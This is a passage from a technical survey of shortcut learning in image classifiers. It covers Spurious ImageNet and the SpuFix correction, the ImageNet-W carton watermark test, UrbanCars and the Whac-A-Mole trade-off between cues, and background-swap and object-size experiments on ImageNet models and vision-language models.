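The last column of the table is consistent with this explanation, because most networks lost part of their advantage when fine-tuning removed the extra classes. However, networks with 21,000 classes have an easier task, because they can give the feeder its own label, which models with 1,000 classes lack. Two Swin transformers also improved rather than declined, from 0.808 and 0.820 with the 21,000 classes to 0.877 and 0.898 after fine-tuning.

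### Flagpoles, bookshops and pucks

The averages hide large differences between classes. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuning, classes such as "flagpole", "bakery", "wing" and "pole" could still have an AUC as low as 0.5, meaning the model did no better than chance at telling the object from the cue. "Bookshop", where the cue is a shop front, also remained strongly affected. For "flagpole", the cue is a US flag with no pole in view. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags and flagpoles, and a ViT-B that kept all the ImageNet-21k classes scored much higher on "flagpole" than its fine-tuned version, though its score was still low.

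The network seems never to have learned what a puck looks like. It labelled all 75 pictures of ice hockey without a visible puck as "puck", and the AUC was 0.69. In ImageNet photographs the puck is tiny or hidden, while players and boards fill the frame. More pictures of ice hockey would hardly help, though close-ups of pucks might.

Bookshops are a less clear case because the shop front is arguably part of the bookshop, and only a sign too small to read may distinguish it from other shops. A model that can't tell whether a shop sells books or bread lacks information, which is a different fault from relying on a feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues still count the shop front as spurious because their pictures show other kinds of shop.

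### A test chosen by smaller models

A photograph could enter the test only if at least two of four classifiers mislabelled it. The four were the adversarially trained ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B, all trained on ImageNet-1k. This rule puts those four and similar classifiers at a disadvantage. If each of the four mislabelled 20% of all feeder photographs, and their mistakes were independent, each would mislabel 54% of the photographs that at least two of them got wrong. A fifth classifier with the same error rate, whose mistakes were independent of theirs, would still mislabel only 20% of those photographs.

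The published scores partly fit this pattern. Of the networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone, the ConvNeXt, ResNeXt-101 and EfficientNet-B5 models scored between 0.78 and 0.83, and the transformers between 0.85 and 0.88. But the ResNet-101 scored low without being one of the four, so other factors affect the scores too.

The selection rule may therefore exaggerate the benefit of more data. ConvNeXt-L gained 0.107 from ImageNet-21k, whereas ViT-B and the two EfficientNetV2 models, which are less similar to the four selecting classifiers, gained between 0.042 and 0.067. Selection could also explain part of these smaller gains, because every network trained on ImageNet-1k shares its training images, and so presumably many mistakes, with the four. A network pretrained on other images could make just as many mistakes, but different ones that the test does not contain.

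The cues also all come from one ResNet-50. If a large network has learned a fainter cue that the ResNet-50 could not learn, Spurious ImageNet has no pictures of it. A high score for a large model is therefore good evidence that it relies less on these 100 cues, but weak evidence that it relies on fewer cues overall.

The cues also mislead the network on images that were not selected for this effect. Neuhaus and colleagues gathered ten pictures each of feeders, canalside buildings and US flags without consulting any network, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled 6 of the feeder pictures "hummingbird", 8 of the building pictures "gondola" and 7 of the flag pictures "flagpole". They report this check only for the network in which they had found the cues.

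*Corner Cases* (2025) describes painting the object out of ImageNet photographs and recording how often a ConvNeXt-Base still names it. "Gondola" and "snorkel", which are also in Spurious ImageNet, were among the most affected classes. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) proposes generating object-free pictures, which would avoid searching through millions of photographs.

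### Subtracting the cue

Because neural PCA writes the class score as a sum, removing a cue's contribution is simple. SpuFix, the correction that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, subtracts it whenever it is positive:

$$\text{corrected score} = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\ \text{spurious}} \alpha_l^{+}(x).$$

Here $\alpha_l^{+}(x)$ equals $\alpha_l(x)$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the directions that the labellers marked as spurious for class $k$. A feeder can then no longer raise the "hummingbird" score through that direction. The method needs no retraining and no new labels. To apply it to another network, the researchers look for the direction in that network's last layer that has the highest correlation with the original $\alpha$ over the training images of the class.

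| Network | Mean AUC before | Mean AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-1k only | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 (a transformer), ImageNet-1k only | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| EVA-G | 0.919 | 0.925 |

In the network where the researchers had found the cues, the correction raised the AUC for "bookshop" from 0.332 to 0.932. On the 30 pictures gathered without a network's help, misleading answers dropped from 21 to 7. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 points, partly because the original network's answers had been counted as correct on pictures where the object was outside the frame.

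The gains on large models were small, for at least two possible reasons. These models may use the cues less, which leaves less to remove. Or they may represent a feeder in several directions, so that subtracting the single best match leaves most of its influence in place. The second reason is plausible for at least some classes, because models that already score above 0.9 still have trouble with flagpoles and bookshops.

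### Newer models on the same classes

Later tests with these 100 classes mostly concern vision-language models, which take a picture and a question as input and answer in words. These models did not learn from class labels alone, so the tests are only indirect evidence about classifiers. The models can also answer "no" when asked whether a picture shows a hummingbird.

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked three open models from 2024 (Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2 and LLaVA) whether the object appeared in the Spurious ImageNet photographs, which show the cue without the object. The models wrongly answered "yes" for 9.5% to 12.5% of these photographs, compared with about 1% to 2% of pictures with neither the cue nor the object. They were therefore right about most of the photographs that had fooled older classifiers, but the cue still made a false "yes" roughly five to eight times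 as likely.

Hosseini and colleagues also searched for new cues. GPT-4 listed things that often appear with an object, an object detector ranked ImageNet pictures by whether they showed these things, and the researchers kept the cue with the largest effect for each class. For Qwen2-VL, the rate of false "yes" answers was 12.1% with the strongest cue and 0.5% without it. For Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, the rates were 18.8% and 1.9%. On pictures from another collection, COCO, Qwen3.5 gave fewer false "yes" answers than Qwen2-VL when the cue was present (6.8% against 13.5%). Choosing the largest of many measured effects inflates these figures somewhat, and the researchers caution against using them to rank models.

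In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), from the group behind Spurious ImageNet, address the selection problem with a search that adapts to the model under test. They start with a generated image and adjust it until the model reports the object while an object detector finds none. They then search billions of web images for similar real photographs and keep groups of them that consistently fool the model. Across three models and 380 objects, including the 100 from Spurious ImageNet, this search and a simpler text-based one found more than 950,000 images. In a sample of the results for one model, 5.2% of the images did contain the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous.

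Some of the cues are familiar from the ImageNet classifiers, such as waterfalls for "dam" and handwriting for "fountain pen". Others are cues few people would have thought to test, such as beads for "leopard". One model classified pictures of bare mountainsides as "ptarmigan", a mountain bird, possibly because several peaks and ridges share the bird's name.

*DASH* also shows how much such a test depends on the model used to build it. Pictures found with one version of LLaVA-NeXT fooled another version with the same vision component about two thirds of the time, but fooled Llama 3.2 only about 15% of the time. Part of that gap arises because the second LLaVA-NeXT version answers "yes" more readily in general. Model size had little effect. On average over the pictures found with all three models, 18% fooled Qwen2-VL with a language component of 72 billion parameters, and 19% fooled the version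 with 7 billion. Both figures come from pictures that had fooled other, mostly weaker models, so they don't show how many of the larger model's own mistakes a search aimed at it would find.

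## Adding a watermark to every test image

The photographs in Spurious ImageNet were chosen because they fooled certain classifiers, which makes it hard to compare those classifiers with others. Altering every test image in the same way avoids this problem. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues added a watermark of Chinese characters like the one on ImageNet's carton photographs, a cue that heatmaps of VGG-16 had already revealed. They tested networks trained on datasets ranging from ImageNet-1k to 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. They also examined whether training a network to ignore one cue makes it depend more on another.

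### The carton watermark

Many carton photographs in ImageNet-1k's training set have Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or of someone to contact there. By chance, none of the 50 carton photographs in the validation set has them, so the usual test images lack a cue that was common in training. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of all validation images.

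To build their test set, ImageNet-W, Li and colleagues printed six half-transparent white characters across the middle of every validation image. The characters spell the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. Write $A$ for a network's accuracy on the original images and $A^{W}$ for its accuracy on the marked ones. The two measures are

$$\text{fall in accuracy} = A - A^{W}, \qquad \text{carton gap} = A^{W}_{\text{carton}} - A_{\text{carton}}.$$

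The fall covers all 1,000 classes, while the carton gap is the gain on the carton class alone. Both are zero for a network that ignores the mark. ResNet-50 recognised 24 of the 50 cartons without the mark and 44 with it, a carton gap of 40 points.

### Stronger models and more data

The table gives both measures in percentage points. "Hashtags" means pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures labelled with their hashtags. The researchers then either fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet-1k or trained only its last layer.

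| Network | Fall: ImageNet-1k only | Fall: hashtags, fine-tuned | Fall: hashtags, last layer | Carton gap: ImageNet-1k only | Carton gap: hashtags, fine-tuned | Carton gap: hashtags, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.7 | – | – | 40 | – | – |
| RegNet-32GF (convolutional) | 14.1 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 32 | 30 | 22 |
| ViT-B/16 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 26 | 24 | 18 |
| ViT-L/16 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 34 | 20 | 6 |
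| ViT-H/14 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 30 | 18 | 8 |

Among the networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, the fall in accuracy shrinks from 26.7 points to 3.5, but the carton gap narrows only from 40 to 30. ViT-H/14 has about 25 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, though it also differs in architecture and training. In the ImageNet-1k columns it is a masked autoencoder, which first learns to fill in hidden patches of unlabelled images and then trains on labels.

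Masked autoencoders of three sizes give a cleaner comparison because all were trained on the same images with the same method. From smallest to largest, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 lost 4.6, 4.4 and 3.5 points, and their carton gaps were 24, 22 and 30. The larger models lost slightly less overall, but the gaps show no sign that the watermark's link to cartons weakened with size.

The two measures can diverge because a cue is most likely to change the answer when the network is unsure. Suppose the mark adds 3 points to the "carton" score, which multiplies the odds of "carton" by about 20. A network that gave a plain brown box a 50% chance of being a carton now gives it 95%. If the same network gave a hen a one-in-a-million chance of being a carton, that chance rises to about one in 50,000 and the answer is still "hen". A network that recognises hens better will therefore lose less accuracy,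 even if the mark adds just as much to its "carton" score.

The probabilities fit this account. Adding the mark raised the average probability of "carton" over all validation images by 7.6 percentage points for ResNet-50 and by only 0.4 for the masked-autoencoder ViT-H/14. On the carton photographs, it raised the average by 42 points for ResNet-50 and 30 for ViT-H/14.

Hashtag pretraining lowered the carton gap in all four architectures that had it, but after fine-tuning the reduction was only 2 points for RegNet-32GF and ViT-B/16. Training only the last layer always left a smaller carton gap than fine-tuning did, probably because fine-tuning adjusts every layer to ImageNet-1k's marked cartons, whereas a new last layer can only reweigh features the network already has. Some of the shortcut in a network pretrained on billions of images may therefore come from the 1.3 million images used afterwards.

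Other kinds of pretraining also reduced the gap without closing it. A version of ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21k lost 8.6 points and had a carton gap of 28. A RegNet-32GF pretrained on a billion unlabelled Instagram pictures, then fine-tuned, lost 6.5 points and had a carton gap of 18.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet cannot be the only source of the shortcut. Li and colleagues also tested versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, that had not been trained on ImageNet's labels. The carton gaps were between 12 and 16. Some of these versions were trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web images in which cartons often carry watermarks too. The correlation seems to come from how carton factories publish their pictures, so a larger sample of the web would still contain it. Li and colleagues describe this as the first known real-world shortcut in a pretraining collection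 of billions of images.

### How precise the carton gap is

With only 50 carton photographs, one image is worth 2 points. The difference between ViT-L/16's gap of 34 and ViT-H/14's gap of 30 is two photographs. If the mark corrects a share $g$ of the answers and spoils none, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{g(1-g)}{50}},$$

or about 6.5 points for a gap of 30 and 3.8 points for a gap of 8. The reduction from 30 to 8 is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the one from 30 to 18 would not be convincing by itself.

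Retraining the same network also changes the result. Van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet-1k three times. It lost 10.0 ± 0.8 points on ImageNet-W, and its carton gap was 28.7 ± 6.4.

The gap is also limited by how many unmarked cartons a network misses. ResNet-50 missed 52% of them, so it could gain at most 52 points from the mark. A network that already recognised 90% could gain at most 10, however much it relied on the mark. Part of the improvement from pretraining could therefore come from better recognition of unmarked cartons, which is a real benefit but doesn't mean the network relies less on the mark.

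### Hidden pixels and the choice of text

The characters also cover part of each object, which could lower accuracy even in a network that had never seen a marked carton. Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images, some of which had random Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters printed on them. This reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-W from 25.4 points to 5.8. Since the other layers were unchanged and received the same partly covered images before and after retraining, the covered pixels can account for at most about 6 of the original 25 points.

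Misclassification as "carton" explains less than half of the remaining fall in accuracy. ResNet-50's average probability of "carton" rose by 7.6 points, less than a third of its loss in accuracy, so the watermark must also have pushed many images towards other wrong classes. This agrees with the audit by Dreyer and colleagues, who found a watermark unit in a ResNet-50 that mattered for "safe" and "bulletproof vest", among other classes.

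Li and colleagues tried seven texts on ResNet-50 and picked the one that affected it most, which also looked most like the marks in the training set. This choice probably makes ResNet-50 look worse relative to other networks than a randomly chosen text would. The Chinese numerals from one to six lowered its accuracy by only 6.1 points, with a carton gap of 22. A Korean text lowered it by 12.3 points, with a gap of 34, and the English word "shortcut" lowered it by 6.4 points, with a gap of 8. The carton gaps for Korean and English also show that the cue is not limited to one particular set of characters.

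### Scores from 2026

Newer training recipes have not removed the effect in small networks. Van der Wal and colleagues trained DeiT-S, a small transformer that learns partly from the outputs of a larger network, on ImageNet-1k. The watermark lowered its accuracy by 8.3 points, and its carton gap was 28.7 points.

They also changed how the transformers combine information from different patches of an image. In ordinary attention, each patch assigns positive weights to all the others, with more weight on those that match it best. Their version computes a second set of weights that favours the worst matches and subtracts it from the first. This lowered the carton gap to 27.0 in the standard transformer and 23.0 in DeiT-S. The drop in the standard transformer is well within the variation between runs, and three runs are not many for judging the drop in DeiT-S. These experiments do not show how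 the largest classifiers of 2025 and 2026 would do.

In a related test, *SwordBench* (2026) prints the name of a class, such as "church", on pictures of something else. The printed word misled CLIP and a similar caption-trained model, but not DINOv2, which learned from images alone. *SwordBench* suggests that training on captions teaches a model to use written words. These results are not comparable with the carton gaps above, because reading a class name is a different shortcut from associating Chinese characters with cartons.

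### Two cues in one picture

Tests such as Waterbirds contain a single planted cue, while real photographs have many. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two cues at once. Each picture shows a car in the middle of a scene, with another object to its right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. City cars usually appear in places like alleys, next to objects like fire hydrants, while country cars usually appear on forest or field roads, next to a cow, horse or sheep.

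The two cues, the background and the object, each match the car independently in 95% of the 8,000 training images. So both match in 90.25% of the images, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20. The researchers measured how much accuracy drops, relative to data like the training set, when the background, the object or both don't match the car.

An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 97.6% accuracy on data like its training set. A mismatched background lowered accuracy by 15.3 points, and a mismatched object lowered it by 11.2. Both together lowered it by 69.2 points, to about 28%, so testing one cue at a time would have missed most of the drop.

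The table shows these drops after various remedies. During training, group weighting gives extra weight to whichever group currently has the highest error. This method requires labels for the cues.

| Training method | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group weighting, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group weighting, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
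| Group weighting, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group weighting with labels for only one cue reduced that cue's effect but more than doubled the other's. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

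Just Train Twice needs no cue labels for its training images. It trains a first network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. After one epoch (one pass through the training images), an ordinary network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. Its mistakes were therefore mostly pictures with an unusual background, and weighting them taught the second network to ignore backgrounds. After a second epoch, the predictions matched each cue about 71% of the time, and the method reduced the effect of the object instead. Because networks learn the two cues at different times, the cue whose effect the method reduces depends on when the first network stops training.

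### Stronger reliance or lost support

A larger drop for the untreated cue does not have to mean that the network relies on it more. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analysed a linear model in which the core feature and the cues each contribute a fixed amount to the decision. For UrbanCars this would be

$$M = s_{\text{car}} \pm s_{\text{background}} \pm s_{\text{object}},$$

with a plus sign for a cue that matches the car and a minus sign for one that does not. The answer is right when $M$ is positive.

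Suppose the car contributes 2 and each cue contributes 3. If only the object is mismatched, $M = 2 + 3 - 3 = 2$ and the model is right. If a remedy then removes the background's contribution, $M = 2 - 3 = -1$ and the model is wrong, although the object still contributes 3. This happens because the background had been cancelling the object's misleading influence. When both cues are mismatched, the same remedy improves $M$ from $-4$ to $-1$.

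Alavi proves that removing a cue never lowers accuracy on the worst group in this model, even when it lowers accuracy on other groups. Group weighting with one set of labels fits this pattern, because it reduced the drop when both cues were mismatched. CutMix, which trains on images with patches pasted in from other images, does not fit, because it made the drop worse both for the background alone and for the two cues together. However, CutMix was not designed to remove a particular cue, and it may have increased reliance on the background.

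Alavi also tested the prediction on photographs, using a variant of Waterbirds with a copyright watermark as a second cue. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained normally on these pictures had a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%. Randomising the backgrounds in training raised this to 93.4%, but accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermarks instead raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on pictures where only the background was misleading. In both cases the loss was small compared with the gain. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

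Two cues can also weaken each other during training. *MiMu* (2025) reports that transformers trained on images with both a background cue and a watermark cue relied less on the background than transformers trained with the background cue alone.

### Trade-offs on ImageNet

The evidence for such trade-offs is weaker on ImageNet. Li and colleagues retrained ResNet-50's last layer with images altered to counter watermarks, textures or backgrounds. Countering textures or backgrounds raised the carton gap from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three photographs. Countering watermarks increased the effect of replacing the background from 5.2 to 5.3 points.

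A clearer case is a ResNet-50 trained from the start on images repainted in the styles of artworks. Its carton gap was 52, compared with 40 after ordinary training. Repainting should make textures less useful, but it leaves the outlines of the watermark's characters intact and sometimes makes them stand out more.

The large networks relied more on the watermark and less on the background when they were fine-tuned than when only their last layer was trained. After hashtag pretraining, ViT-L/16 had a carton gap of 20 when fine-tuned and 6 with only its last layer trained. Replacing the background lowered accuracy by 2.9 points for the fine-tuned version and 7.3 for the last-layer version, compared with 6.5 for a ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet-1k alone. ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14 showed the same pattern. Which of these networks relies least on shortcuts can therefore depend on the cue.

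### A separate last layer for each cue

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several last layers on top of the same network. One sees ordinary images, and each of the others sees images altered to disrupt one known cue. A further small classifier estimates which kind of alteration an image shows. If $f_d(x)$ are the class scores from the layer for alteration $d$, the final scores are

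$$f(x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, f_d(x).$$

Keeping the layers separate avoids conflicts between alterations, such as repainting that makes a watermark more visible. On ImageNet, the method reduced ResNet-50's accuracy drop on watermarked images from 25.4 points to 6.2, its carton gap from 30 to 10 and the effect of replacing the background from 5.2 to 3.8, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The carton gap was 18 for a single last layer trained on all the altered images, and 36 for separate layers averaged equally, without a classifier to choose between them.

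Adding the watermark to every test image reduced the carton gap less in larger networks. In the three masked autoencoders, the gap went from 24 to 6 for ViT-B/16 and from 22 to 12 for ViT-L/16, but only from 30 to 28 for ViT-H/14. ViT-H/14's overall fall still shrank from 3.5 points to 1.1.

Last Layer Ensemble requires a list of the cues and a way to alter each one. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues had the exact outlines of the cars and objects, and they trained the whole network. When they trained only the last layers, accuracy still dropped by 43.3 points with both cues mismatched. The quality of the alterations also matters. Alavi raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 94.1% by training on exact replacements of backgrounds and objects, but only to 72.0% with replacements made by an image generator, partly because many of the generator's edits failed to change the cue.

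### When treating one cue helps with others

Stojnić and colleagues say their 2026 results contradict the Whac-A-Mole pattern, because correcting only for JPEG settings also reduced the effect of resizing and cameras.

The two findings are compatible if learning to ignore one cue helps a network ignore another only when the two share a signal. Compression, resizing and camera traces all lie in fine pixel detail. An alley and a fire hydrant have little in common visually, so learning to ignore one need not help a network ignore the other. Even among the pixel traces, the benefit does not always carry over. Blurring some training images clearly reduced sensitivity to compression and resizing but had little effect on sensitivity to cameras.

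Alavi tested for such a benefit by adding eight unrelated cues to small pictures of cats and dogs. Removing the link between four of the cues and the label did not protect the network against the other four. Its accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only those remaining cues were misleading.

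## Changing the background, and the size and place of the object

Few classes can be identified by a watermark, but nearly every photograph has a background, which often correlates with the class. Insects are often photographed on leaves, for example, and trucks on roads. Researchers measure how much classifiers depend on backgrounds by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Most of these tests concern correlations that already exist in ImageNet, unlike Waterbirds, whose designers deliberately introduced the correlation.

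### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect, fish and vehicle. The resulting test, ImageNet-9, has 450 photographs per class. A segmentation program cut out the objects, and the researchers pasted each one onto a background from another picture of the same class or from a picture of a random class. Both versions have the same rough edges, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a matching background:

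$$\text{background gap} = A_{\text{same class}} - A_{\text{random class}}.$$

Backgrounds alone contain a lot of information about the object. Networks trained on pictures with the objects covered up still classified 40% to 50% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this information came from the covering itself. A network trained only on cut-out objects classified about 23% of the covered pictures correctly, probably because the size of the covered box gives a clue to the object.

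Background gaps were 13 to 22 points for networks trained on ordinary pictures of the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on the whole of ImageNet. In about 35% of test pictures, a network trained on the nine classes recognised the object in the original photograph but not on a random background, though some of these failures must be due to objects being cut out roughly.

For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network output the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, because the researchers searched many backgrounds for each object. The most effective insect background made the network misclassify 52% of the other objects.

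### Whether more accurate networks depend less on backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but generally had smaller background gaps. Of five ImageNet networks they compared in detail, the least accurate, MobileNetV3-Small, scored 15.7% on backgrounds alone and had a gap of 13.6 points. The most accurate scored 20.6% and had a gap of 7.8 points. A ResNet-50 in the middle of the accuracy range had the smallest gap, 6.0 points, so the trend was uneven.

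The improvement disappears if we compare relative increases in error rate instead of changes in percentage points. A mismatched background raised MobileNet's error rate from 30.3% to 43.9%, a relative increase of 45%, and the most accurate network's from 14.6% to 22.4%, a relative increase of 53%.

Training data made a clearer difference. ResNet-50's gap was 14.3 points after training on the nine classes and 6.0 after training on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons. Training on 16 times as many pictures of the same nine classes raised accuracy but hardly changed the gap, as theory predicts for extra images from the same sources. Sorting the same pictures into 144 classes instead of nine reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Neither explains most of the difference, which may instead come from ImageNet's pictures of other classes, a possibility they left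 open.

These networks are now old. ImageNet-9 is still in use, for instance on 72 models in *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026), but a newer test varies the mismatch by degrees. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. They measured how related two classes are by comparing the weights $u_i$ and $u_j$ that a classifier's last layer uses for them,

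$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert},$$

and combined the results from ten classifiers. A hen and another bird have a small distance on this scale, while a hen and a television have a large one.

In all 35 models tested, including convolutional networks, transformers and caption-trained models, accuracy fell as the distance grew, by 9 to 19 points from the most related backgrounds to the least related. Given only the background, models had the right class among their top five answers up to about 40% of the time. The rates were highest for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and BEiT, a family of transformers, and lower for the other convolutional networks. This supports the earlier finding that newer networks can extract more from a background.

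The steady decline depends on how one defines distance. When Bersch and colleagues measured it with a dictionary's hierarchy of word meanings instead of classifier weights, the curve had a different shape. Some backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural scenes, showed the opposite trend.

### Confident answers from the edge of the picture

A network can also be confident when it sees very little of a picture. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for a small set of pixels $S$ that was enough for a confident answer with all other pixels masked:

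$$f_c(x_S) \ge 0.9,$$

where $f_c$ is the network's probability for its original answer. Their method repeatedly masks the pixels that seem to matter least and stops before the probability drops below the threshold.

For Inception v3, a convolutional network with 77% accuracy on ImageNet, the sets of pixels covered 9% of the image on average. They clustered near the borders, although the object is usually near the centre. For a pizza, most of the pixels showed the plate's outline and the table, and for a traffic light, they showed sky.

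High confidence on a mostly blank picture could be a quirk of the network, since it never saw such pictures in training. Carter and colleagues therefore tested whether the remaining pixels carry real information about the class. They kept 10% of the pixels in every ImageNet picture, chosen by the same kind of procedure, and trained new networks on the result. These networks reached 71.4% accuracy on validation pictures reduced in the same way. On CIFAR-10, new networks trained on 5% of the pixels reached 95.0%, almost the same as with whole pictures. Networks trained on a random 5% reached only 51.3%.

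This test has a weakness, because a new network could learn to read the first network's answer from the pattern of kept pixels. The procedure keeps the pixels that support that answer, which the first network reached after seeing the whole picture. The sets were also specific to the network that produced them. One ResNet-18 classified its own 5% sets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, trained the same way on whole pictures, got only 25.8% of them right. Keeping the same strip of border in every picture would better test how much information borders contain.

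### Small and off-centre objects

ImageNet photographs tend to show a large object near the centre. The experiments in *Corner Cases* changed the object's size and position. The researchers cut out each object's bounding box, the rectangle annotators had drawn around it, and painted over the gap. They pasted the box back at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or another picture's. The table shows accuracy for boxes in the centre that cover a quarter or a sixteenth of the picture.

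| Network | Quarter, own background | Quarter, other background | Sixteenth, own background | Sixteenth, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 79.8% | 67.4% | 59.6% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.4% | 55.9% | 45.8% | 11.8% |
| CoAtNet | 72.7% | 45.5% | 40.8% | 5.3% |
| Hiera-B | 74.1% | 47.3% | 49.5% | 4.6% |
| MViTv2-S | 70.5% | 48.0% | 41.4% | 5.4% |

Changing the background hurt every network more when the object was small. ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million parameters, lost 12 points with the larger box and 39 with the smaller one. Moving the object to the corner usually mattered less than shrinking it.

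Higher accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures did not make the networks trained only on ImageNet-1k more robust to a new background. CoAtNet, Hiera-B and MViTv2-S, which are transformers or hybrids of transformer and convolutional network, all beat ResNet-50 on normal pictures by more than 3 points, but with the larger box, a new background lowered their accuracy by 22 to 27 points, compared with 17 for ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-B lost the least at this size and was the only network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but it also differs from the others in architecture and training.

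Two experiments with ResNet-50 separate these influences better. The first compared an older training recipe with a newer one that alters and mixes the training pictures more heavily. The newer recipe raised accuracy on the usual test from 76.1% to 80.3%, but lowered it from 46.6% to 36.4% when the object appeared in a large box in the corner of another picture.

In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 on equal numbers of pictures with each combination of size, position and background. Accuracy for small central objects on another background rose from 11.8% to 54.6%. For large ones it rose from 55.9% to 75.3%, only 2 points below the accuracy on their own background. Fine-tuning didn't change the network's size of 25 million parameters, so it was already large enough to recognise these objects.

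### When context is legitimate

One objection is that these tests penalise sensible behaviour, since people use context too. If a table tennis ball covers only a few pixels, the players and the table are better evidence than the ball. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. On this view, it is sensible for a network to use the surroundings when the object is tiny, and its errors on pasted pictures come from an artificial test.

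This is a fair objection to the results for the smallest objects, but the background can also override an object that is clearly visible. In another experiment, *Corner Cases* pasted nine dog breeds and a turtle onto backgrounds strongly associated with other classes, such as "gondola" and "snorkel". When the animal was in the centre and covered a quarter of the picture, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 45.4% for ConvNeXt-B and from 78.6% to 16.0% for Hiera-B.

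How easily a background overrides an object depends on the class. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background, with each object spanning more than half the picture's width or height. Compared with the same objects on plain grey, a background of buildings lowered accuracy on aeroplanes by 51 points, while clouds lowered it by only 4. For dogs, no background lowered it by more than about 2 points. No combination raised accuracy above the grey version by more than 1.3 points, so even a typical background was of little help when the object was easy to see. (A pasted background may help less than a natural one.)

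These failures occur across networks. Li used 20 of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest assignment of one background to each object, then tested the other 20 on new photographs. Pasting an object onto a background had little effect by itself on 14 of those classifiers. Their average accuracy was 50.3% with randomly assigned backgrounds and 43.7% with the hardest assignment. Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the drop.

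Bersch and colleagues found signs of such overriding inside the transformer ViT-B/16. In some of its errors, many patches pointed to the correct object, but the final answer was wrong. Re-ranking the answers using the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures they analysed. However, most of the extra errors on unrelated backgrounds came from pictures in which few patches pointed to the object.

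Comparisons with people are scarce. Xiao and colleagues judged, without measuring it, that networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the object in most ImageNet photographs. Carter and colleagues asked four people to classify 100 CIFAR-10 pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels. They got 19.2% right, compared with about 94% for people shown whole pictures, whereas networks classified the reduced pictures almost as well as whole ones. This shows that networks can use patterns that people cannot see, but not how well people would classify a clearly visible aeroplane in front of a building, which is the comparison needed to assess the objection.

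### One architecture, three training methods

Another way to study backgrounds is to remove parts of a picture. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used ViT-B/16, which has about 86 million parameters and processes a picture as 196 patches. They removed one patch at a time and recorded the drop $\Delta_k$ in the probability of the correct class. Their main measure compares the most influential patch outside the object's bounding box with the most influential one inside:

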